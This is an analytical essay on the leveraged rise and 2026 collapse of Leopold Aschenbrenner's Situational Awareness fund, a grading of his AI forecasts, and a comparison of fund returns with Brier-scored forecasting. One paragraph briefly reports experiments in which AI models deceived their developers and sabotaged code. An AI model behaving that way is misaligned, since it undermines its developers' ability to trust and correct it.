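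Borrowing turned these losses into forced sales. A bank that lends against shares requires the borrower's own money to make up some minimum part of the position, and demands more cash when it falls below that. This demand is a margin call. Suppose a fund with $100 of its own borrows $200 and holds $300 of shares, and the bank's minimum is 25%:

1. The shares fall 15%, to $255. The fund still owes $200, so it has $55 of its own, or 22% of the position.
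2. To get back to 25%, it has to cut its holding to $220, so it sells $35 of shares and repays that much of the loan.
3. Its sales push the price down another 5%. The holding is now worth $209 and the fund's own money is down to $44, which is 21%.
4. It sells another $33, and the price falls another 5%. The fund has $35 left.

The price has fallen 23% in total, and the fund has lost 65% of its money. Even if the price returned to its starting point, the fund would have only $86, because it sold part of its holding near the bottom.

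Other traders can make this worse once they know what the fund owns. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that rivals worked out Aschenbrenner's positions and shorted them, betting that he would have to sell. He told his investors that the situation resembled a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability".

Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan had called for collateral that the fund couldn't produce, according to AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026). The fund tried to raise cash by selling private stakes, including $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares, but that deal fell through. Before the market opened on Thursday 30 July, Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm, bought most of the listed portfolio at more than 10% below its market value. If a fund holds $3 of shares for each dollar of its own money,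 selling them all at a 10% discount costs it 30% of that money, on top of its earlier losses.

The sale repaid the lenders, and the fund kept its stake in Anthropic. Reports differ on how much the fund sold. AI World says it sold its entire listed portfolio. According to *Wall Street’s AI Wunderkind Lost 67% in One Month* (Duprey, 2026), Aschenbrenner wrote in his November letter that the fund had closed its short positions and sold about half of its listed holdings.

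### What borrowing did to the gains

Here is what a fund makes or loses at different levels of borrowing, ignoring interest and assuming that it doesn't trade along the way:

| Shares held per dollar of its own | If the shares double | If the shares fall 30% | Gain needed to recover from the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | +100% | −30% | 43% |
| $1.50 | +150% | −45% | 82% |
| $2 | +200% | −60% | 150% |
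| $3 | +300% | −90% | 900% |
| $4 | +400% | everything, and it still owes 20 cents | impossible |

Stanciuc and AI World both say the fund's leverage was about four to one. Roytburg says it borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, which would mean it held $4 to $5 of shares per dollar. At either level, a 30% fall in the shares would have wiped out the fund if that leverage applied to all of its money and it couldn't sell any shares first. A third of the money survived, so the fund probably borrowed less relative to its total size, including the private stakes, or cut its positions during the fall.

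Whatever its exact leverage, the fund must have kept borrowing more as it made money. Suppose it had started 2026 with $3 of shares for every dollar of its own money, and the shares then rose 85%. Each dollar of its own would have grown to $3.55 while the debt stayed at $2, so its leverage would have dropped to about 1.6. A 30% fall would then have cost it 47%. A fund that had borrowed more each month to keep its leverage at 3 would have lost 90% in the same fall.

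That monthly borrowing also makes the gains look more impressive. A gain of 439% in six months is about 32% a month. At a constant leverage of 3, the fund would make that if its shares rose 10.8% a month, or 85% over the half-year. At a leverage of 4, they would need to rise 60% over the half-year. Those are still excellent six-month results, but in a year when South Korea's Kospi index had doubled, a rise of 60% to 85% in AI shares is much less surprising than 439%.

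### The fund against the chipmakers

A fairer test compares Aschenbrenner's returns with what an investor with no special insight would have made by buying chipmakers and borrowing as heavily as he did. AI World uses the VanEck Semiconductor ETF, a fund that tracks large semiconductor companies, as a stand-in for his purchases. The ETF roughly doubled between January 2025 and the end of July 2026.

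For an investor who borrows and keeps his leverage constant, growth is approximately

ln(final money ÷ starting money) = L × ln(S) − ½ × L × (L − 1) × σ² × T − (L − 1) × i × T

where L is the leverage, S is how many times over the shares have grown, σ is their yearly volatility, i is the interest rate and T is the number of years. The middle term is the cost of buying more after rises and selling after falls, which keeping the leverage constant requires. With a volatility of 40% and interest at 5%, $100 invested in January 2025 would have become roughly:

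| Investment | Value at the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers, no borrowing | $200 |
| Chipmakers, leverage of 2 | $290 |
| Chipmakers, leverage of 3 | $320 |
| Chipmakers, leverage of 4 | $280 |
| Situational Awareness | $540 |

The figures for borrowing are rough because they depend on the assumed volatility, but no amount of borrowing would have brought a basket of chipmakers to $540. The strongest evidence for Aschenbrenner in the returns is that even after the crash, the fund was well ahead of an investor who had borrowed to buy the sector.

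The difference came from which companies the fund chose. 晓静 reports that it first bought SK Hynix at about 180,000 won a share, and that the price later reached about 2.92 million won, 16 times as much. The fund grew about 16-fold between January 2025 and June 2026. So an investor who had bought SK Hynix at that first price and sold at the peak would have done about as well as the fund without borrowing.

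Aschenbrenner deserves credit for picking SK Hynix. But a fund that holds a few volatile shares in a booming sector will usually end up far ahead of the sector or far behind it, and several of his holdings rose for the same reason, a shortage of memory. His software shorts added almost nothing, because software shares fell only about 4% over the 19 months, according to AI World's calculations.

The Anthropic stake accounts for much of what is left. The fund invested in early 2025, when the company was worth about $60 billion, and had made 14.8 times its money at the offering price, according to 晓静. Shortly before the listing, Hedgeweek estimated the stake at $5 billion, about half of the fund. Anthropic's shares had no market price until the listing, so the fund's 88.5% gain through September rested partly on an estimate of their value.

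### Why the disclosed holdings don't show the results

Aschenbrenner's reported results stop at the end of September. AI shares fell sharply in October, so people have tried to guess the fund's later losses from its 13Fs, the quarterly lists of American-listed holdings that large investment managers have to file with regulators.

The fund was up 88.5% for 2026 at the end of September. In November, Klotter (2026) wrote in *Nicht schon wieder* that it had lost 92% of its value that year. Klotter seems to have mistaken a fall in the fund's disclosed holdings for a loss. Most of that fall came from the sale to Citadel, and selling reduces disclosed holdings even when the fund makes a profit.

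Fortune (2026) explains that the filings leave out short positions and foreign shares. They therefore missed the fund's software shorts, its SK Hynix shares in Seoul, and its stake in Anthropic, which was still private. Managers also report options at the value of the underlying shares, which can be many times what the options cost.

The fund's disclosed holdings were worth $1.58 billion on 30 September. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, the largest was a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October. If the fund kept all its shares, it lost about $255 million on them, or 2.5% of a $10 billion fund. But it may have sold them before the fall, and its losses on options can't be calculated from the filing.

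Anthropic now matters more to the fund than any of these shares. Half of the fund's money is in Anthropic, so a 10% fall in Anthropic's price lowers the fund's value by about 5%. BigGo Finance reports that the shares traded as low as $73.85 on 25 November, 11% below the offering price.

### Grading the essay

Reviewers began grading Aschenbrenner's essay well before the fund collapsed. Delisle (2025), in a review also titled *Situational Awareness*, compared the essay's numbers with public data a year after publication and found that they mostly held up. He cautioned that such measurements are noisy and asked others to look for mistakes, especially in his estimates of how quickly algorithms were improving. Dubach's May 2026 review also covered the political predictions. Each reviewer chose which predictions to examine, so neither scored the whole essay.

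Here are some of the main predictions, with the evidence up to late 2026:

| Prediction in June 2024 | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bigger computers and better algorithms each make training about three times as effective every year | Delisle found the pace roughly right up to June 2025 | Mostly right |
| AI models will soon master GPQA, a test of graduate-level science | The best score rose from about 60% to 94% | Right |
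| Letting models think for longer will make them much more capable | OpenAI released such a model, o1, in September 2024 | Right |
| Electricity will limit the growth of AI in the United States | Buyers of large gas turbines face waits of up to six years | Right |
| A large technology company will earn $100 billion a year from AI by about mid-2026 | Google had not got there by May 2026, and Anthropic reached an annual rate of $81 billion in October | Late |
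| Open models will fall far behind | The best open models are months behind the best closed ones | Wrong |
| The American government will take over AI development by 2027 or 2028 | It has not, and it loosened export controls on AI chips | Unlikely, but still open |
| AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | AI now does much of the coding and some of the research | Open, and looking likelier |

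The last prediction is the most important, because the essay's account of superintelligence depends on AI speeding up its own development. The sceptical argument that no AI has carried out major research by itself is much weaker than it was in the first half of 2026, because of the autumn's results in mathematics. These include the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpöge that the blogger Mowshowitz described.

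The independent evaluator METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that, by October 2026, the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, as 晓静 reports. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research. At OpenAI, AI agents did about eight days of work for every day a human researcher worked, up from 0.7 days in May 2025.

This doesn't yet amount to replacing a researcher. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in his November letter that AI might write 50 times as much code while the number of experiments only doubled, because experiments need scarce computers and some human judgement. It now seems quite possible that his forecast will come true by its deadline, the end of 2027.

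Dubach thinks the essay's worst technical misjudgement was about safety. Aschenbrenner expected that researchers could probably keep AI systems aligned with human intentions, partly because models tended to generalise in harmless ways. Later experiments found models deceiving their developers and sabotaging code. Aschenbrenner wrote before most of this research existed, but investors who used the essay to judge AI's risks got an answer that now looks too optimistic.

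Dubach attributes the mixed record to the type of process Aschenbrenner was forecasting. Computing power, spending and electricity use had followed fairly steady trends for years, and he extended those trends further than most people were willing to. Elections and diplomacy don't follow trends like that. This suggests that his success at forecasting AI is weak evidence of how well he would forecast the government's response to it.

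It is hard to tell how much of the essay was foresight and how much was inside knowledge. Dubach argues that the prediction about longer thinking deserves credit because researchers inside the laboratories had not yet agreed on the value of letting models think longer when the essay came out. But OpenAI released o1 only five months after Aschenbrenner left, and must have been working on it while he was there. The predictions about electricity are better evidence of foresight, since a former safety researcher had no obvious advantage in forecasting the market for gas turbines. Dubach also points out that careful readers of industry research could have worked out most of the predictions separately, but they lacked Aschenbrenner's argument that all of these trends would compound.

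### Was he right and overleveraged, or lucky and overleveraged?

Many commentators concluded that Aschenbrenner's thesis was right but that he borrowed too much. Stanciuc says that the lesson of the crash "was not about the thesis" and blames poor risk management. The essay's good record on technology and the continued construction of data centres support this view. An investor who had bought the same shares without borrowing would have lost heavily in July, but no bank could have forced him to sell.

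If borrowing explains why the fund lost 67% in July when the shares it held fell about 30%, it also explains much of the 439% gain. It is therefore inconsistent to blame the loss on borrowing and credit the gain to foresight.

Critics think the fund had a run of good months, inflated by borrowing, and that the crash was predictable. Aschenbrenner's caution since then gives this view some support. He told investors that the market had "humbled" the fund, and he stopped borrowing and suspended short selling. Hedge fund manager Cliff Asness joked to The Free Press that "You never go full Kelly", but a fund that follows Kelly's rule for sizing bets doesn't go broke if its beliefs are accurate. If the fund's leverage was close to 4, it was probably betting far more than the rule allows.

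After the fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026, its results alone no longer show that it had any skill. If the first two quarters of 2026 were equally good, the fund gained an average of 68% per quarter from January 2025 to June 2026, with a t-statistic of about 2.9. That is above the usual threshold of 2 but below the threshold of 3.9 for the best of 1,000 funds. Including the third-quarter loss lowers the t-statistic to about 1.8, even before subtracting what chip shares earned.

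The two records are more informative together. In his June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he expected investors to catch on to AI in stages, starting with Nvidia, then other chip companies and memory, then electricity suppliers and natural gas, and later Google. A bet on much higher interest rates would come after that, and he thought rates could rise above 10% after inflation.

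These were public forecasts about prices, made before the fund opened. The bets on chips and electricity paid off well. The interest rate bet had not paid off by May 2026, when Dubach puts the ten-year real rate at between 2.0% and 2.4%, compared with about 2% in mid-2024. Aschenbrenner had described that bet as a long shot. I think the results count in his favour overall. Naming memory chips in 2024 is better evidence of foresight than the 439%, because borrowing can't exaggerate it and he did it before anyone knew the result.

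The essay also helps explain which part of the fund failed. Stephen Witt of the New Yorker, quoted by Prajan, lists the troubles of traditional software companies among the predictions that came true. Yet software shares were only about 4% lower after 19 months, and they rose when a rise would hurt the fund most. Aschenbrenner may have been right that AI would hurt these companies but wrong about how soon their share prices would fall. AI World suggests he underestimated how hard it is for customers to leave a software supplier that holds their data and handles their legal compliance.

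Aschenbrenner's November letter contains new predictions that readers will be able to check. 凤凰AI研究院 (2026), in *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入*, reports that he expects Claude to be fully automating half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November 2027, though he admits that the curve behind these dates is assumed, not fitted to data. He also forecasts that the leading laboratories' combined revenue will reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, about seven times the current level.

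Professional investors expect Anthropic's share of that to be between $120 billion and $200 billion. If Anthropic and OpenAI each had revenue of $300 billion, Aschenbrenner's forecast would be too high by at least $400 billion, but Anthropic's shares would probably rise, and his fund would make a great deal of money.

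## How do returns compare with scored forecasts as a record of skill?

In scored forecasting, people state probabilities for events with clear outcomes, and a formula called a scoring rule grades those probabilities once the outcomes are known. If Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast proves $400 billion too high but his fund still makes a large profit, the mistake would show up in a scored forecast but not in the fund's return.

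The best-known formula for scoring forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950. It counts a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and squares the gap between the stated probability and the answer. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster's record is the average over all the questions.

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, show why counting correct calls isn't enough. Suppose an event has a 60% chance. Alice says 60% and Bob says 100%. They both expect a yes, so they are right equally often, but Alice will average 0.24 and Bob 0.40. The expected score has two parts:

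expected score = P × (1 − P) + (f − P)²

where P is the event's true probability and f is the forecast. The first part is the same for everyone. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only for someone who states the true probability. So a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what he believes. The log score, which tracks a Kelly bettor's wealth, has the same property.

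Calibration is a narrower test than the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose one event has a 90% chance of happening and another has a 10% chance. Someone who says 50% for both is perfectly calibrated, because on average half of such events happen, but those forecasts don't show which event is likelier. Someone who says 100% and 0% is badly calibrated, but the forecasts are much more useful and have an average Brier score of 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the first forecaster.

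Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Someone who knows only that a kind of event happens 10% of the time can always forecast 10% and average 0.09, which looks far better than Alice's 0.24. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each score with the score from always forecasting the base rate. Other researchers compare forecasters who answered the same questions, or use a market's prices as the benchmark.

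Scores avoid many of the problems that make returns hard to interpret. Fame doesn't get a forecaster better questions, and borrowing can't improve a score. Fees don't affect scores either, whereas the AI agent that traded on Kalshi in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* paid $26 in exchange fees in a month, on a starting balance of $200. One very bad forecast also adds at most 1 point to a total that may cover hundreds of questions.

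But scored forecasts also need many questions to show skill. If events have a 60% chance, a forecaster who says 60% beats one who says 80% by an average of 0.04 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The expected lead reaches two standard errors after about 100 questions. The portfolio of 20 AI shares that amounted to 1.6 independent bets a year would take about 60 years to make 100 independent bets.

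### Scored forecasts about AI

People with good scores on other subjects can still be poor at forecasting AI. The best evidence comes from a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics or superforecasters, most of whom had earned that title by finishing in the top 2% of an earlier tournament.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. On AI they were far apart. Here are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

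| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The tournament as a whole favoured people who expected little change, since many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Expecting little change probably helped the superforecasters on most questions but hurt them on AI.

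The experts' lead on AI may not show better judgement, though. Experts were further off than superforecasters on climate technology because they expected more progress. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters said $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, which was right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

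The same numbers show how someone can get rich on poor forecasts. Suppose a market had set its prices at the superforecasters' probabilities, and a bettor had used the experts' probabilities to size his bets by Kelly's rule. Betting on the four AI questions in turn, he would have multiplied his money by about 65, although he had given the Olympiad result less than a 9% chance. His gain would show only that the market's forecasts were worse than his. The four results are also closer to one independent success than to four, because faster AI progress made all of them more likely.

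Even a good score on these questions, which cover the past three years, is little help in deciding whose forecasts to believe about more distant matters such as superintelligence. The Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views of the long-term risks to humanity.

The Institute also began surveying a standing panel on AI in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first three rounds. The panel is too new to have much of a record. Some members doubted that AI would soon help solve any of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. They argued that these differ in kind from olympiad problems, which gifted students can finish in an afternoon. Mowshowitz reported that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, by November 2026.

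The panel also shows how easily a forecast can become impossible to grade. For one question, members predicted how votes would divide between several scenarios for AI progress, but the Institute's report presented these figures as the scenarios' probabilities. A commenter on the forum post *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that a scenario with 55% of the expected vote doesn't have a 55% chance of happening, and the Institute changed the wording.

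A public survey by the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software fixes | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
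| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These are good forecasts of capability, although part of the jump had already happened. OpenAI's o3 had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% by the time the organisers updated the survey's figures. Respondents who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so the survey couldn't show whose timeline was better.

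The biggest miss was on revenue, the forecast that matters most to investors. The starting figure was out of date, but even from the correct one, about $6.4 billion, the two- or threefold growth that many respondents assumed would have given at most $19 billion. Epoch AI notes that the respondents were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else. An investor who bought Anthropic's shares in early 2025 because he expected revenue to grow fivefold made a better forecast than they did. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had also been much too pessimistic about revenue, and somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks.

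The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to repeat the exercise, and their answers are due at the end of December. Some other forecasts for 2026 already have grades. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the venture investor Nathan Benaich, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard. Its editors graded this a "hit" because the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached first place in a web-development ranking in July, but noted that it was not an overall lead.

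The State of AI Report publishes dated predictions and grades them every year, which few investors do, so its record is better than most. But its editors grade their own work, and they don't attach probabilities to their predictions, which rules out a Brier score. The report's *Predictions* page opens with the calls they got right, and someone who read only those couldn't tell how often they were wrong.

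### Grading the same forecasts by accuracy and by profit

Returns and scored forecasts agree fairly well as records of skill when everyone answers the same large set of questions, but much less among ordinary traders in real markets.

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 world events, either by trading in prediction markets or by stating probabilities. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But the stated probabilities were more accurate than market prices when people worked in teams and the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. This advantage was largest at the start of long questions, the stage that most resembles an early bet on AI.

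*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the best traders were also the best forecasters. It followed people who had finished in the top 2% by market earnings or by Brier score. In a later season, both groups stated probabilities on the same scored questions and did about equally well. This is the best evidence that market earnings can identify good forecasters.

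Among tournament traders below the top 2%, rankings by earnings were less consistent from one season to the next than rankings by Brier score. The researchers had expected this, because a single large bet can account for much of a trader's gains. This matters for AI investors because an AI fund makes far fewer separate bets than the tournament had separate questions.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on AI systems. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, asked 23 models to forecast 1,367 real events, 76% of them in sport, and simulated betting a dollar on each market according to the forecasts. Five of the models, all from 2025, did as follows:

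| Forecaster | Brier score | Money back per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 94 cents |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 90 cents |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 86 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 91 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 88 cents |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 81 cents |

The most accurate of the five models lost the least money and the least accurate lost the most, but Grok 4 ranked second on accuracy and fourth on returns. The estimates of how much each model got back per dollar are uncertain by 4 to 10 cents, so the order of the middle three could be due to chance. Even GPT-5, which was about as accurate as the market, lost 6 cents on the dollar.

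A worse forecaster can also earn more. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, an event has a 60% chance and its contract costs 50 cents. One model says 45% and another says 90%. The first is closer to the true chance and has the better expected Brier score, 0.26 compared with 0.33. But it bets on no and loses an average of 10 cents a contract, while the second bets on yes and gains an average of 10 cents.

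*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* gives a formula that explains this. If a bettor who states a probability f buys 2 × (f − m) contracts at price m (a negative number means buying no), then on every question, before trading costs,

profit = (the market's Brier score − his Brier score) + (f − m)²

The model that forecasts 90% buys 0.8 of a contract, for an expected profit of 8 cents. It loses 8 cents by being less accurate than the market and gains 16 by disagreeing with it. So someone on the right side of a badly wrong price can exaggerate a great deal and still profit. This would apply to someone who expected far too much of AI in 2024, when most investors expected far too little.

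The same study tested this on newer models, using simulated trades that didn't move prices. Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol were all more accurate than the market and earned between 27% and 39% when they staked by this rule. The five models that the study highlights rank in the same order by accuracy and by profit, except that the top two are swapped. But two versions of GPT-5.5 were less accurate than the market and still made money, one of them about 17%. The agent's 24% gain in the study's live test on Kalshi excludes its best three and worst three trades. With them, it gained 80%, so a few trades produced most of its profit.

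Among people who trade with their own money, profit is a much worse guide to accuracy. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises Joshua Della Vedova's study of 222 million prediction-market trades. Ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. Ordinary traders tended to buy late, when the likely winner was already expensive, and someone who buys at 85 cents has to be right 85% of the time to break even.

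Good probabilities may still be profitable. Picking the winning side is a crude measure of accuracy, because someone who always bought the favourite would look accurate without knowing anything. Della Vedova also found that accuracy and profit moved together in share options, where traders have more ways to use what they know. Trading options is closer to what AI investors do.

To find the skilled traders among the winners, Gomez-Cram and colleagues reran accounts' Polymarket trades 10,000 times with random outcomes. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the biggest winners beat this benchmark, and that about 60% of the apparently lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events. Of the accounts the researchers classed as skilled, 44% stayed skilled, compared with about 10% of mutual funds in a parallel test. But Akey, Grégoire and colleagues warn in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction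 Markets?* that the modest month-to-month persistence they found may come from which traders remain in the sample.

A trader may pass such a test by using private information or by judging public facts well, and *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) points out that the test can't distinguish between the two. The same doubt applies to an investor who has just left an AI laboratory.

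A whole group can profit because one event turned out as its members had bet. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* found that 50.6% of traders made money in areas where more than 60% had voted Republican in 2024, compared with 33.7% in areas where less than 40% had. Traders in the Republican areas did better because they had bought more Trump contracts and Trump won, not because they were better forecasters. Among areas that voted the same way in 2024, traders in those that had been more Republican in 2020 earned less. People who held AI shares during the boom may also have profited without being better forecasters.

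Copying the winners doesn't work reliably. Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, found that 69% of 1.54 million Polymarket accounts had lost money, while the top 1% made 89% of the profits. They then built a system that copied accounts with strong records. In simulated trading, it made 283 purchases and gained $44, but it would have lost $12 without one trade on the cryptocurrency ether that earned $56. With real money, it made 20 purchases and lost $3.

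### What returns capture that scores miss

Investors have money at stake, which gives them a reason to think hard that survey respondents may lack. Epoch AI suspects that many people in the 2025 survey didn't think much about public concern over AI and chose a round number such as 1% or 2%. But Atanasov and colleagues cite research in which markets worked well without real money, so the investors' advantage is probably smaller than it sounds.

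Returns also reflect which forecasts the investor thought mattered. The AI Digest survey had 11 questions, and the one about revenue counted no more than the one about public opinion. An investor who was sure that revenue would surge could bet half his fund on it. The size of a bet is useful evidence when it reflects a forecast rather than a taste for risk.

Scored forecasters can only answer the questions they are given. None of the 11 questions was about memory chips or electricity, two of the subjects on which Aschenbrenner's predictions from 2024 did best. Noticing that a question matters may be a large part of foresight, and a Brier score doesn't measure it. An investor always gets a result, even if it is hard to interpret, but a forecasting question can become impossible to grade. One survey question was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion, but OpenAI removed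 that category from its framework in April 2025.

### What to ask an investor for

Investors could make their records much more informative about AI by publishing four things:

1. Dated theses, written before the result. Each should name an event, a deadline and a probability, and say what other investors expected at the time. Aschenbrenner's forecast of $1 trillion in laboratory revenue by the end of 2027 has an event and a deadline. If he gave it a 70% chance, he would score 0.09 or 0.49, and readers could add that to his other forecasts.
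2. The full list of bets, including losses, short positions, foreign shares and stakes in private companies, with the size and date of each. American regulators' quarterly filings leave out much of this. Without the full list, nobody can tell whether one trade made the whole gain, as it did for Jia and Sun's system.
3. Results without borrowing, next to those of a basket of AI shares over the same period. The investor should also show when he first decided to buy AI shares, since this comparison leaves that decision out.
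4. An account of where each large profit came from. If he predicted that a company's sales would double, he should show that they did and that the share price rose because of it, and not because of a takeover bid, a subsidy or a general boom.

Suppose a fund doubles its clients' money in a year by holding $2 of shares for every dollar of its own. Ignoring interest, the shares gained 50%, 15 points more than a basket of AI shares, which gained 35%. In January the manager had written that orders at one chipmaker would double by September. They did, and the jump in the chipmaker's share price when it announced them accounts for 9 of the 15 points. The other 6 came from a takeover bid that he hadn't predicted. His clients earned 100%, but the evidence that he can forecast AI is the 9 points from the orders he predicted and whatever credit he deserves for buying AI shares at all.
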